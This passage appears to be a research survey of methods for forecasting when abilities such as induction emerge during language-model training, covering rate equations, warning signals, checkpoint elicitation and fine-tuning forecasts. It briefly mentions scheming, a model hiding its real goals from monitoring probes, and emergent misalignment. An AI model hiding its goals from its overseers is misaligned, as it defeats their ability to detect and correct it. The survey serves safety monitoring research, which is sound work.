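Howe's rule relies on a regular ratio that it doesn't explain. Dong starts from a theory that a circuit forms much as a crystal does in a cooling liquid, where small clusters of molecules form and dissolve until one happens to grow large enough to survive. In Dong's account, random variation between training batches keeps pushing the parts of a circuit into and out of alignment, and the ability appears when the last parts align at once. An almost complete circuit earns no reward, so training doesn't preserve it.

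Dong's rate equation for this process is

J = N · ν · σ(c) · e^(−βK) − D

J is the rate at which the circuit forms, and its inverse is the average wait. The other terms are as follows.

- N is the number of sites, meaning places where a missing part could form, which are mostly attention heads that have not yet specialised in something else.
- ν is how often training makes an attempt.
- σ(c) is the drive, which depends on c, the share of the training data that rewards the ability. Below a minimum share, the drive is zero.
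- K is the number of parts that still have to align together, and β sets the cost of each one. Each extra part multiplies the average wait by e^β.
- D is the rate at which training destroys partly formed circuits.

Dong measured the drive by continuing to train public Pythia models on a mixture of plain text and passages of repeated tokens. In the smallest model, with 70 million weights, induction never formed in 12 runs where repeated passages made up 26% or less of the data. It formed in four out of five runs at 28%. Larger batches did not help when the share of repeated passages was below the minimum, although they gave the model more repeated text in total. The minimum share was lower in larger models, at about 17% for one with 410 million weights.

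Dong combined the measured terms to make predictions for three new mixtures of conditions, and the errors were 1%, 8% and 112%. The 112% error was for a case near the minimum share, where, according to the theory, the terms stop being independent. The equation is therefore least reliable when it is unclear whether the ability will form at all.

The claim that parts must align together rests mainly on artificial tasks. In the cleanest one, the model must say whether the number of ones at K particular positions is odd or even. A model that knows all but one of those digits can do no better than guessing, so partial circuits get no reward. Dong built some of the parts, then measured how long the rest took to form. With three parts missing, circuits with three, four and five parts in total had median waits of 4,550, 6,225 and 5,412 steps. The wait depended on how many parts were missing and hardly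 on the size of the circuit.

Dong withdrew part of an earlier experiment with a different task, in which each answer was the sum of several previous tokens. For sums of three or more tokens, the models had found an algebraic shortcut that needed only two tokens, so the measured waits did not show how much delay extra parts add.

Evidence from real models is less direct. Dong disabled single heads in Pythia models that had recently acquired one of seven abilities. In the 32 cases that could distinguish the theories, removing one necessary head left a median of 17% of the ability, while removing a random head left all of it. If each part had contributed its own share, 50–83% should have remained. But these tests were on finished circuits, and a circuit that fails when any one part is removed could still have formed gradually.

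The size of β is also a problem for the idea of a rare event. In the odd-or-even task, an extra part made the wait at least 11 times as long. In Pythia, Dong estimates β at 0.23, so an extra part makes the wait only about 1.26 times as long. Dong concludes that most parts of real circuits form early because they are useful by themselves, and that the circuits do not form through a blind search. This leaves chance alignment to explain only a small final step.

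### Dong's clock

The rate equation lets us predict when a model will acquire induction from when its previous-token head formed. The previous-token head has one part and the induction circuit has two. If the other terms are the same for both, they cancel, and the ratio of the average waits is e^(β(K − 1)), which is e^β for K = 2. Dong fitted this ratio to five Pythia models and got 1.241, so the predicted time for a new model is 1.241 times the time at which its previous-token head formed.

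Dong fixed this number before testing it on six other models. Five were Pythia models trained on the same data with duplicate documents removed, and the sixth was the billion-weight Pythia model, which is larger than any used for the fit. All six predictions were within 25% of the observed date, with a median error of 5%. A cruder version using only one attention score at step 512 had a median error of 12.8%. Dong also measured a ratio of 1.244 in a billion-weight OLMo model.

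The 5% error is less impressive than it sounds. Dong estimated dates between checkpoints by interpolation, and the Pythia models that Howe examined all jumped between steps 512 and 1,000. Interpolating Howe's induction scores on a logarithmic scale puts the halfway point near step 730, no matter when between those checkpoints the jump happened. An error of 5% there is less than 40 steps, which is too small to detect with checkpoints 488 steps apart.

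Since these Pythia models jump at about the same point in training, a forecaster who ignored the precursor and always predicted the average jump point of the five fitted models might have done about as well. Dong compared the precursor with 200 randomly chosen heads, whose predictions were off by 42.5% on average, but a fixed prediction is a harder baseline to beat. The result for OLMo is more informative because that model jumps after a different number of tokens, but it is only one model.

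Dong also applied the same β to the ability to name the recipient in a sentence with two people. Dong counted four necessary parts by disabling heads. For four parts, the formula gives a ratio of about 2, and the measured ratio was 2.1. Dong made this comparison after seeing the data and does not count it as a prediction.

The clock also depends on an assumption called mixing, which Dong states but can't prove. Before the jump, the random movement of the weights has to explore the available region quickly compared with the length of the wait. If it does, the chance of forming the circuit in the next step is the same however long the run has already lasted. If it doesn't, the theory doesn't prove the formula for the average wait. The assumption is harder to defend in a real run, where the region keeps changing as the model learns other things. Dong argues separately, from computational complexity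 theory, that the computation needed grows exponentially with the number of parts in tasks like the odd-or-even one, but no such theorem exists for transformers.

### Steady growth or a chance event

In the solvable attention models, a hidden quantity grows steadily throughout the plateau, so a forecaster can extrapolate it to predict when the plateau will end. The calculation is deterministic once the starting weights are fixed.

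If formation is a memoryless chance event, in contrast, there is no trend to extrapolate. When the average remaining wait is 1,000 steps, a 90% interval runs from about 50 steps to about 3,000, and it stays the same after another 1,000 steps without a jump. A developer could not predict the exact step, however close the jump was. They could still estimate the odds, such as a 10% chance in the next 100 steps or so, and a precursor forming could show them that the rate had risen.

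Howe's results favour steady growth between the alarm and the jump. In all 15 held-out runs, the jump came 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. If that wait were memoryless with an average of 975 steps, only about 11% of jumps would fall in that range. In these runs, most of the randomness in the jump's timing therefore arises before the alarm.

Dong found both kinds of plateau in artificial tasks by training 60 seeds at each level of difficulty. On easy tasks, the waits were nearly identical across seeds, with a variation of 7%. On the hardest tasks, their distribution was close to memoryless. Larger batches also make waits more regular, because they average out the noise that chance alignment relies on. Dong cites earlier experiments in which waits were far more regular when every update used the full dataset. Frontier runs use very large batches, which should make their plateaus more regular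 for a given task, but harder abilities have the opposite effect.

*Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) falls between the two. The plateau lasted about 1,600 steps with a dataset of 10,000 examples and about 3,950 with 20,000. Its length varied substantially across seeds, which the paper attributes to the chance involved in finding a shallow way out of a saddle point. A forecaster could predict the typical length of these plateaus and still be badly wrong about any one run.

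The proportional rule can't distinguish between the two accounts. If a lower learning rate slows everything by the same factor, the precursor and the jump both happen later and the ratio of their times stays the same, whether hidden growth or chance attempts cause the plateau. Dong's ratio of 1.24 is close to Howe's 1.19, but the two use different thresholds for the precursor and for the jump, so the agreement may be partly accidental.

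Dong presents the clock as a counterexample to the view that new abilities appear at random times. The blog post *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* takes that view, claiming that nobody can predict exactly when a capability will appear, even within a single run. The two disagree less than they seem to, because the clock starts only once the previous-token head has formed, and Dong tested it in advance only for induction. The clock can't predict when the precursor itself will form, or when an ability will appear if its precursor is unknown.

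One of Dong's experiments also shows that a precursor can mislead. Dong trained the smallest Pythia model on plain text before adding the repeated passages that reward induction. With no delay, induction formed after about 500 steps, and with a delay of 600 steps it took about 1,100. After a delay of 3,600 steps, it did not form in 4,400 further steps. The previous-token head had kept growing throughout the delay, so an alarm based on that head alone would have been false. The loss on held-out text fell smoothly the whole time.

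Dong's explanation is that other skills had taken up the attention heads that induction needed. Induction formed in all six runs when Dong reset only the weights that control where heads attend, but resetting the weights that control what the heads pass on had no effect. On this account, N in the rate equation had become too small. A forecaster would therefore need to track both whether the precursor exists and how many heads remain free.

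No independent group is known to have repeated Howe's runs or Dong's clock. The two manuscripts do not cite each other, and together with Xu's measurements they support the basic order, in which previous-token attention appears before or together with induction. Testing whether the precursor can also predict when the jump will happen in a large model would require training the same model from many seeds, with checkpoints every few steps around the jump, and no public set of language models provides this.

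## Warning signals that need no known circuit

Howe's and Dong's forecasts rely on an already known circuit, and for most abilities no such circuit is known. Several groups have therefore looked for signals that a developer could compute on any network, without knowing which ability is coming or which part of the network will produce it. Most of the evidence is that these signals move somewhere near a jump whose timing the researchers already knew.

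### Losses that move together

Max Hennick and Guillaume Corlouer propose a very general signal in *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (2026). The developer chooses a set of examples, the probe set, and records the model's loss on each one at regular intervals during training. The developer computes how strongly the losses on each pair of examples rise and fall together over a sliding window of recent steps. These values form a covariance matrix with one row and one column per example.

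A new skill, unlike a memorised example, helps with many examples at once. When training first finds the weights for the skill, each small step towards or away from them shifts the loss on all those examples in the same direction. The losses should therefore fluctuate together before the skill is good enough to lower them noticeably.

The warning signal is the spectral heat capacity, which is the variance of the matrix's eigenvalues. Suppose the losses on four examples each fluctuate with a variance of 1. If the fluctuations are independent, the eigenvalues are 1, 1, 1 and 1, and the heat capacity is 0. If they are perfectly correlated, the eigenvalues are 4, 0, 0 and 0, and the heat capacity is 3. The participation ratio, which here counts the shared patterns of movement, falls from 4 to 1. Calculating these quantities takes little compute because it only requires running the model on the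 probe set.

In a forum post, Hennick compares the method to the way engineers monitor the steel vessel around a nuclear reactor's core. Neutrons slowly make the steel brittle, so engineers calculate the vessel's lifetime in advance and keep checking the steel, for example with sensors that detect stress waves from growing cracks. A forecaster would similarly want an expected date from theory, and measurements to correct that date. But unlike the engineers, who know they are listening for cracks, an AI developer may not know what to look for.

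Hennick also explains why some transitions might give no warning. The network is like a ball in a valley. In a second-order transition, the valley flattens gradually before the ball leaves, so the ball takes longer to settle after each disturbance and wanders further. An observer can measure both changes in advance. In a first-order transition, the ball jumps to a different valley while its own is as steep as ever, so there is nothing to measure beforehand. Dong modelled circuit formation on crystal formation, which is a partial exception because an observer could at least see the first cluster large enough to survive. If Dong is right, a general signal might give only a short warning. Hennick thinks that neural networks have transitions of both orders.

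Hennick and Corlouer tested the signal on transitions that they could date independently: the steps in deep linear networks, grokking, the formation of induction heads, and emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrowly harmful material starts to behave badly in general. Hennick reports that the signal worked in basically all of these settings without tuning. But Howe, whose own label-free probe failed its confirmation test, points out that Hennick and Corlouer give no lead time or false-alarm rate and don't compare the signal with simpler ones.

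A reader of the post asked whether the signal detects sharp transitions or any learning, since one eigenvalue should also grow relative to the others when a model learns a skill gradually. The definition supports this worry. If the losses on ten related examples all fall steadily during the window, they are perfectly correlated, and the heat capacity is as high as it would be for shared fluctuations of the same size. The heat capacity also depends on the size of the fluctuations. If a change in the learning rate doubled every entry in the matrix, the heat capacity would quadruple even if the model was learning nothing new.

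The same reader asked how anyone could choose a representative probe set for something like scheming, where a model hides its real goals. Hennick accepts that any method of this kind has this problem, because it misses changes that don't affect the chosen examples. A small random sample is enough for simple tasks, but probably not for a large language model. So even without knowing the circuit, the developer still needs examples that the new ability would affect.

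### The shape of the loss around a checkpoint

Other signals come from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that studies models in which many different weight settings give almost the same loss. In the podcast interview AXRP *38.2* (2024), Jesse Hoogland explains its central idea, that the geometry of the loss around a model's weights holds information about the model's internal structure. Researchers can track how this geometry changes during training.

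Their main tool is the local learning coefficient, which describes the region of nearby weight settings whose loss is within a small margin ε of the current loss. As ε shrinks, the region's volume shrinks roughly as ε^λ, and the exponent λ is the coefficient. For a single weight w with loss w², the region is 2√ε wide, so λ is 1/2. For loss w⁴, it is 2ε^(1/4) wide, so λ is 1/4. A lower coefficient means a flatter region, where the weights can change more without affecting the loss much. Researchers interpret the coefficient as a measure of the model's effective complexity.

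When a network builds new structure, its loss typically falls and the coefficient rises. Other stages barely show in the loss curve, but the coefficient falls, as if the model were simplifying something it had already learned.

Hoogland and colleagues used the coefficient to divide the training of transformers into stages, which Howe classifies as retrospective detection. Researchers who work with the coefficient say that in some toy models it seems to show a transition earlier than other measures, but they don't know if it changes early enough to detect a structure as it starts to form.

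*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) studies a related signal. A network with perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy might be about to grok or might never grok, and these cases look the same on the usual metrics. In earlier work on modular arithmetic, Xu found that the weights moved mostly along a single direction, and focused on the curvature of the loss across that path. The network didn't grok when Xu suppressed the part of the gradient perpendicular to the path. But increasing the curvature did not make grokking happen sooner, so a rise in curvature is not enough to conclude that a jump is near.

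*Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) attributes grokking to low-loss regions that are poorly aligned with one another, and uses this account to find runs in the original grokking set-up that never grok. These runs show that several commonly used indicators are not sufficient on their own to predict grokking.

### Curvature and rank

Mainali and Teixeira derived their measures from the staircase model. The simplest relies on the loss curve bending sharply at each step. They took the second derivative of the loss curve's autocorrelation, which measures how closely the loss at one time tracks the loss a little later. In the solved model, this second derivative peaked while the data directions were being learned, and the curvature of the weights' overall size peaked at about the same times, so these peaks mark the steps as they happen.

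Effective rank, which estimates how many of a weight matrix's directions matter, could give an earlier signal. A weight matrix acts along several independent directions, each with a strength called its singular value. Mainali and Teixeira divide each singular value by the sum of them all, then take the exponential of the entropy of the resulting shares. Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. If one has 97% of the total and three others have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2.

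In the solved staircase example with four data directions, the effective rank of the output weights gives advance notice of the first and last transitions. The weights start equal, so their effective rank is 4. By time 20, it has fallen to about 2.3 because the first direction is growing fastest, while the loss has fallen by only about 2%. The first transition comes at time 31. Between times 200 and 400, the effective rank rises from about 3.2 to 3.7, while the loss falls by only about half a percentage point. The last transition comes at time 560.

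Mainali and Teixeira applied the measure to their attention-only transformers with one to four layers. To separate the stages, they recomputed the rank without the directions they assumed had converged first. In models with at least two layers, the rank dipped around the time in-context learning appeared, most clearly for the matrices that combine queries and keys. The one-layer model, which can't acquire the ability, showed no such dip, which makes it a useful control, though it is only one model.

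They describe the dips as "preceding/coinciding" with the jump and give no lead time. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the dips would have warned a developer in time. In a grokking network, their measure of distance from the final weights settled only as the test error dropped, so it would have given no warning even if the final weights had been known.

### A ratio from hidden states

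The signal from Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, uses only a network's hidden states, the lists of numbers that it computes internally for each input. Yang fits a set of round clouds, all of the same width, to the hidden states. The clouds only observe the network and don't affect its training. If the hidden states have no clear groups, the best fit puts all the clouds in the same place, at the average. The signal is

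β/β_c = β · λ_max

where β is one divided by the variance of a cloud, and λ_max is the variance of the hidden states along their most variable direction. The ratio therefore compares the spread of the hidden states with the spread of a single cloud. Yang shows that moving the clouds slightly apart changes the fitting loss by an amount proportional to 1 − β·λ_max. When the ratio is below 1, separating the clouds makes the fit worse. Above 1, it improves the fit, and the clouds split along the most variable direction. Yang treats this crossing as the moment at which the network's representation can first support distinct concepts.

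The clouds separate slowly at first, at a rate that depends on how far β is above β_c, so visible structure can appear long after β crosses β_c. Yang explains grokking this way. In a network learning modular arithmetic, the ratio crossed 1 within about 40 steps. By step 100 it indicated the new phase, about 8,400 steps before test accuracy began to improve.

That lead time is long mainly because the alarm came almost at the start of training, and the alarm is a poor guide to when the jump will happen. The wait between the two depended strongly on weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training. Under Yang's fitted law, halving the weight decay makes the wait about 2.3 times as long. With no weight decay, none of three runs left the plateau. If the ratio also crossed 1 in those runs, as Yang's theory suggests, all three alarms would have been false.

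Yang also tested the ratio on image models that learn without labels. When the representations were gradually collapsing during training, the ratio moved eight epochs before a measure of accuracy did. That is useful, but it warns of failure rather than a capability jump. In a control task, where a network predicts how an image has been rotated, the expected pattern didn't appear.

In the language-model experiment, Yang trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into many simpler features, on a finished Pythia model with 160 million weights. The experiment therefore didn't follow a language model through training. Yang scored each feature's purity, meaning how strongly it favors one part of speech. The top tenth of features after 5% of the autoencoder's training ended with an average purity of 0.82, against 0.47 for the bottom tenth and 0.22 for chance. This predicts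 which features will be easy to interpret, but the scoring needs part-of-speech labels, and the predictions are about the autoencoder, not the language model's abilities.

### Repetition and collapse on the plateau

Gopalani and Hu found signs of a plateau in the model's own output. Their small transformer, which adds neighbouring numbers in a list, soon learned the easiest part of the task, which was to copy the first number. It then got stuck, and its answers became repetitive. Within about 50 steps, roughly 80% of its output tokens were the same as the next one. The hidden states at different positions also became nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

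Both measures began to fall between steps 50 and 150, while the loss was still barely moving, so they changed up to about 100 steps before the jump. They also respond to the cause of the plateau. When Gopalani and Hu made attention on the correct positions ten times stronger from the start, the similarity peaked at only about 0.6.

A developer can compute repetition and similarity without knowing the correct attention pattern, which the measure of attention to the right positions requires. But the warning signs vary with the task. On running totals, where neighbouring outputs are never equal, the model used only a few different tokens but didn't produce long runs of the same one, and the similarity reached 0.8. A developer who counted only consecutive repeats would have missed this plateau.

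Gopalani and Hu then looked for the same signs in language models early in pretraining. They gave 100 science questions to Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights and had them generate eight tokens for each. The average similarity between hidden states was 0.4 to 0.65 before training and rose above 0.9 within a few steps. In the OLMo-2 model with 7 billion weights, it fell from about 0.93 at step 150, the earliest checkpoint available, to about 0.43 at step 600.

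This is by far the largest model in any of these tests, but Gopalani and Hu did not compare when similarity fell with when any particular ability appeared. They checked only the start of pretraining, and it is unclear whether the representations collapse again before later jumps. If they do not collapse again, the signal can show only that the model has left its first plateau.

### Predicting how a run will end

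Routine training measurements (telemetry), such as loss, accuracy and gradient statistics, can predict some outcomes well. Naik, Nguyen and Singh (2026), in *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry*, trained 23,788 image classifiers for up to 15 epochs each, varying the learning rate, batch size and other settings. Besides loss and accuracy, they recorded how consistent the gradients' direction was, how fast the weights grew and how many units were inactive.

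They then trained a predictor on the finished runs and tested it on a fifth of the configurations, held out from the start. Given only the settings and the first five epochs, it accounted for 92–99% of the variation in final accuracy. It also ranked a run from the better half above one from the worse half at least 98% of the time. Even one epoch was enough for useful predictions. Adding the internal measurements to loss and accuracy always improved the predictions, although sometimes very little.

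Naik and colleagues also predicted which runs would fail, either because the loss diverged or because the final accuracy was too low to be useful. Predicting final accuracy or failure is different from predicting a new ability, because the developer has already chosen the task, the network trains directly on it, and thousands of similar runs are available to learn from. None of this may be true for a new ability in a frontier run. They deliberately included many borderline runs, so their error rates don't describe an ordinary set of experiments, and they advise against stopping runs automatically.

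*Mechanism-Driven Monitors for Preemptive Detection of LLM Training Instability* reports experiments that deliberately introduced faults into language model training, such as low-precision arithmetic in the attention layers or too high a learning rate. Internal measurements flagged these faults thousands of steps early. The designers of the monitors knew what each part of the network was supposed to do, and therefore what a fault should look like. They have no such reference for an ability that the model has never had.

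### How the signals compare

The table includes only signals for which there is a reported test. A dash means that no figure is known.

| Signal | Lead time | False-alarm rate | Tested on held-out runs | Largest model tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral heat capacity (Hennick and Corlouer) | — | — | — | — |
| Local learning coefficient (Hoogland and colleagues) | None; used after the fact | — | — | — |
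| Effective rank (Mainali and Teixeira) | Before or during the jump | — | — | Four-layer attention-only transformer |
| Hidden-state ratio (Yang) | About 8,400 steps in grokking | — | — | 160 million weights, already trained |
| Repetition and similarity (Gopalani and Hu) | Up to about 100 steps in a toy task | — | — | 7 billion weights |
| Telemetry (Naik and colleagues) | 10 of 15 epochs, for final accuracy | — | Yes | ResNet-18, an image classifier |

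The empty false-alarm column matters most, because a general signal has more ways to be wrong than one tied to a particular circuit. Nobody knows how many transitions a large language model goes through in pretraining. If there are thousands, a detector that responds to all of them could raise alarms almost constantly. Supporters of the geometric approach expect transitions to differ in size, with the largest the easiest to find, but a dangerous ability could come with a small one. For example, performance could improve sharply on a small group of examples while hardly changing on the rest of the probe set.

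Filling in much of the table for induction would take little compute or effort, because Howe's models are small and the training code and run records are public. Anyone could repeat the 30 ordinary runs and the 15 blocked ones, then compute the heat capacity, the effective rank and Yang's ratio at every evaluation. This would show how early each signal moves before the induction jump and how often it moves when no jump can follow. The runs with changed learning rates and batch sizes would also show whether an alarm threshold still works when training settings change.

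## What checkpoint monitoring would need

To use a warning signal on a live run, a developer needs a procedure that begins before training and ends in a decision. It has seven parts:

- a named capability, with a test that settles when it has arrived
- elicitation, which is the work of bringing out an ability that a model has, by prompting, fine-tuning or tools, so that the test doesn't underrate it
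- a signal that moves before the capability arrives
- checkpoints close enough together to catch the signal in time
- calibration runs, which show how long the wait between signal and arrival usually is
- blocked runs, which show how often the signal is false
- a rule, written before the run, for what an alarm triggers

Howe's recipe for laboratories covers the test, the signal and the runs, but leaves out elicitation and how to respond to an alarm. Induction needs no elicitation, because a language model shows it by predicting repeated text. An ability such as breaking into a computer network is much harder to see in an unfinished model.

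### A test of the capability itself

A poorly chosen test can miss a jump. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed a model with 30 billion weights through five stages of pretraining and measured how often it fixed the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems solved by reading files, editing code and running commands. Over the last third of the third stage, the model's success rate rose by 4.35 percentage points, while its combined score on conventional tests of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and code rose by 0.09 points.

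Most of the gain came before that. The success rate was 10% at the end of the second stage, 23% two-thirds of the way through the third, and 27% at its end. At the start of the third stage, the developers added transcripts of agents at work to the training data and lengthened the training context from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. The experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes, but the developers chose when to make both.

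*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) showed that using knowledge of the test tasks during training confounds claims about emergent abilities. Some jumps follow a change in the training data, so a developer can anticipate them from the training schedule alone and should plan tests around each change. These jumps shouldn't be used to calibrate a plateau formula, because their timing depends on when the developer changed the data.

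### Elicitation at an unfinished checkpoint

A pretrained checkpoint has learned to continue text, not to follow instructions, so if it receives a bug report it may write another bug report. Its score then understates the abilities that a little further training would bring out.

Qin and colleagues got around this without changing the weights. They presented each task as the log of an agent's work and had the model continue it. A model that already followed instructions wrote the first three steps, and the team checked that these didn't reveal the solution. A program ran each command the tested model wrote and added the result to the log. If the tested model repeated itself or gave up before editing any file, it got one hint.

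The format of the log made a large difference. The table gives the share of 100 bugs that two models fixed per attempt, with the same weights throughout. (JSON is a rigid data format, Markdown is lightly formatted text, and XML puts labelled tags around each item.)

| Format of the log | Qwen3.5 (35 billion weights) | MiMo-V2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| JSON | 4% | 15% |
| Markdown | 22% | 31% |
| XML | 27% | 38% |
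| Markdown with XML tags | 33% | 42% |

A developer who tried only JSON would have concluded that the first model could barely do the task. Even the best format probably leaves some ability hidden. Of all 500 bugs, the unfinished models fixed 34% and 38%, and their post-trained versions fixed 49% and 74%. Qin and colleagues tested the post-trained versions with different software, which may explain part of the difference.

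The number of attempts also matters. An older Qwen model fixed 7% of the bugs per attempt, but it fixed 24% at least once in eight attempts and none in all eight. The 24% figure is the relevant one for someone who can check the results and try again, so it should be reported in tests for dangerous abilities.

Giving a checkpoint several attempts at each problem can also hint at what it would solve after reinforcement learning. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes a model with 1.5 billion weights that failed 29 school mathematics problems when it always chose its most likely next token, and solved them after reinforcement learning. Before that training, it could already solve about a quarter of them on any one random attempt, and all 29 within 64 attempts. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to early checkpoints and finds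 that checkpoints that could solve more problems in several attempts generally solved more afterwards.

Failure in every attempt is weak evidence that a checkpoint is safe. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, trained three small language models on artificial tasks that combine simple steps. Some checkpoints could carry out every step reliably, yet reinforcement learning didn't improve them because they never produced a complete solution to reward. After a modest amount of training on combining the steps, reinforcement learning brought large gains. A checkpoint that scores zero may therefore be one short training stage away from the ability, so a developer should also test the separate steps.

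*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) defines elicitation as making behaviour the model can already reach more reliable, and creation as extending what the model can reach. Testing a checkpoint with better prompts and more attempts can reveal only abilities the model can already reach, so a developer would also have to monitor post-training.

### What elicitation costs

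Qin and colleagues ran 4,000 attempts per checkpoint, eight for each bug. With their limits of 30 steps per attempt and 2,048 tokens per step, testing one checkpoint on a single benchmark could generate up to 246 million tokens. Fine-tuning every checkpoint before testing it requires still more compute, and Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *HE-SNR*, describe the resulting scores as a lagging indicator that requires exorbitant compute.

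Wang and colleagues propose a measure that takes less compute because the model only has to process 500 successful bug-fixing transcripts, about 12.5 million tokens. It uses the model's uncertainty at the hard points, where the model fails to rank the right token first or second. At these points, a stronger checkpoint typically spreads its probability over about three candidates, while a weaker one spreads it over four or more. The measure closely tracked SWE-bench scores after fine-tuning in models with up to 560 billion weights. The team works for Meituan, which makes the main models tested, and chose transcripts that resemble its own fine-tuning data.

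The loss itself is a poor substitute. Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, trained 50 versions of a model with a billion weights, varying the data and the training objective. They used perplexity, the exponential of the loss, to predict which of two versions would do better after fine-tuning. The predictions were wrong more than 60% of the time, worse than chance. A classifier that combined five measures was still wrong for about a quarter of the pairs.

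### Fine-tuned copies as an early signal

Fine-tuning can reveal what a checkpoint can do now and also give warning of what later checkpoints will be able to do, even if nobody knows the circuit involved. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to predict when models would acquire an ability that every available model still lacked.

Snell and colleagues used public OpenLLaMA models of 3, 7 and 13 billion weights, saved at many points in training. When a checkpoint was given only a few examples in its prompt, its score on a task stayed at the floor until its pretraining loss fell below a certain value, then rose. The scores of fine-tuned copies began to rise at a higher loss, meaning in weaker models, and at a higher loss still with more fine-tuning data. Snell and colleagues measured where the rise begins for several amounts of data,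 then extrapolated down to the few examples that fit in a prompt.

The formula for the score is

score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is the checkpoint's pretraining loss, B is the floor, E is the loss at which the score starts to rise, and A is the slope of the rise. E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples D:

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

They fitted A, B, k, α and C to all the fine-tuning results together, then set D to the number of examples in the prompt. For GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the formula predicted a rise in scores at a loss of 2.006, and the larger models' scores began to rise at 1.984.

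They fitted the formula only to checkpoints of the smallest model and tested it on the larger ones. A prediction counted as a success if it came within 0.1 nats. All four predictions succeeded, although three of the GSM8K checkpoints had already passed the true starting point, with scores below 3%. To see how early the method works, they then withheld the checkpoints closest to the jump. The table gives the error in nats.

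| Last checkpoints withheld | GSM8K (mathematics) | MMLU (exam questions) | CommonsenseQA | CoLA (grammar) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.022 | 0.041 | 0.003 | 0.064 |
| 1 | 0.069 | 0.043 | 0.985 | 0.026 |
| 2 | 0.087 | 0.076 | 0.102 | 0.165 |
| 3 | 0.110 | 0.664 | 0.616 | 2.217 |
| 4 | 0.044 | 2.308 | 0.581 | 1.039 |

Only 6 of the 16 predictions made with checkpoints withheld were successful, and several of the failures were very large. The earliest successes came from models trained with less compute than the first model with the ability: 4.3 times less for MMLU, 3.9 for GSM8K, 2.3 for CoLA and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA. If the same ratios held within a single run at constant speed, a forecaster could predict between day 14 and day 32 that a jump would happen on day 60. That is far more warning than a precursor circuit gives, but the forecaster would not know which of the early predictions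 to trust.

The margin of 0.1 nats is also wide for large models, because their loss falls slowly. Snell and colleagues tried the method on APPS, a set of hard programming problems that the 70-billion-weight LLaMA 2 model almost never solves. They predicted that models would begin to solve these problems at about 325 billion weights. The 90% interval was only 0.062 nats wide, but it ran from 244 to 509 billion weights, so an error of 0.1 nats could mean a model several times larger or smaller. Checking this forecast would require training a larger model on the same data.

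In 2025, *Predicting Emergent Software Engineering Capabilities by Fine-tuning* extended the method to SWE-bench with models of 8 and 14 billion parameters. Fine-tuning raised the success rate from 5% to as much as 44%, and the fitted curves closely matched the measurements (R² of 0.95 and 0.99). A close fit to small models is weaker evidence than a correct forecast for a larger one, as the results on withheld checkpoints in the earlier work show.

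The method needs a lot of fine-tuning. Snell and colleagues used six to nine checkpoints per task, several amounts of data, and two random samples of each amount. With six amounts of data, for example, each capability would need 72 to 108 fine-tuning runs. Fine-tuning methods that take less compute may help. On MMLU, adjusting the weights along a single direction per matrix moved the starting point about as far as adjusting all of them, while longer prompts did not move it. The method also needs a few hundred examples of the task. For a dangerous ability, that means writing a training set and producing copies of the model that are better at it.

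For security, what a fine-tuned copy of the model can do may matter most, because a thief who steals the weights can fine-tune them. The danger therefore begins when a fine-tuned copy succeeds, well before the model does so from a prompt. A developer worried about theft should forecast that earlier date, but Snell and colleagues use the fine-tuned copy's success as their signal, so it gives no advance warning. They also don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or uncovers an ability that is already there.

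### Time between the alarm and the jump

Howe's proportional rule makes it possible to work out how much time a precursor alarm would leave. As an illustration, suppose that a jump comes on day 60 of a run and the alarm comes at 0.843 of the wait, the median ratio in Howe's small models. The signal crosses its threshold on day 50.6, which gives a lead of 9.4 days. If the developer saves a checkpoint every 2 days, the crossing may go unnoticed for up to 2 days. If elicitation and testing take another 5 days, the worst case leaves 2.4 days to act:

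time left = 0.157 × (day of the jump) − (days between checkpoints) − (days of testing)

Alarm times varied widely in Howe's runs, and the latest alarms came at 0.898 of the wait. An alarm that late would give a lead of 6.1 days, and in the worst case the jump would come about a day before the tests finished. Even with an alarm at the median time, a jump before day 45 would leave no time in the worst case. 2.4 days is also far short of the month or more that Anthropic needed to strengthen its protection against theft.

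Since the lead is a fraction of the elapsed time, checkpoints at equal intervals are more frequent than needed late in the run and too sparse early on. A developer could instead save one whenever the elapsed time has grown by 3%. The gap would be about 43 minutes on day 1 and a day and a half on day 50, and about 230 checkpoints would cover a 90-day run from its first few hours. Some signals don't need saved checkpoints. The training program can compute a previous-token score, for example, by running a short text through the model during training. Testing is harder to speed up, so for jumps in the first weeks the developer would have to prepare the tests in advance or pause the run.

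Dating a jump takes less work in calibration runs, where it has already happened. Baherwani and colleagues found the first Pythia checkpoint with an ability by binary search, repeatedly testing the middle checkpoint of the range that contained the jump. This takes about 8 tests instead of 154. The method relies on a model keeping an ability once it has it. This held in their tasks, but one of the Pythia models that Howe examined partly lost its induction ability later in training.

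### False alarms across many capabilities

A developer would monitor many capabilities at once, and small false-alarm rates add up. If 50 monitored capabilities each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, and none will arrive during the run, the expected number of false alarms is 2.5. If the alarms are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. Alarms that share a cause, such as a change of learning rate, would cluster, making both a run with no false alarms and a run with several at once more likely.

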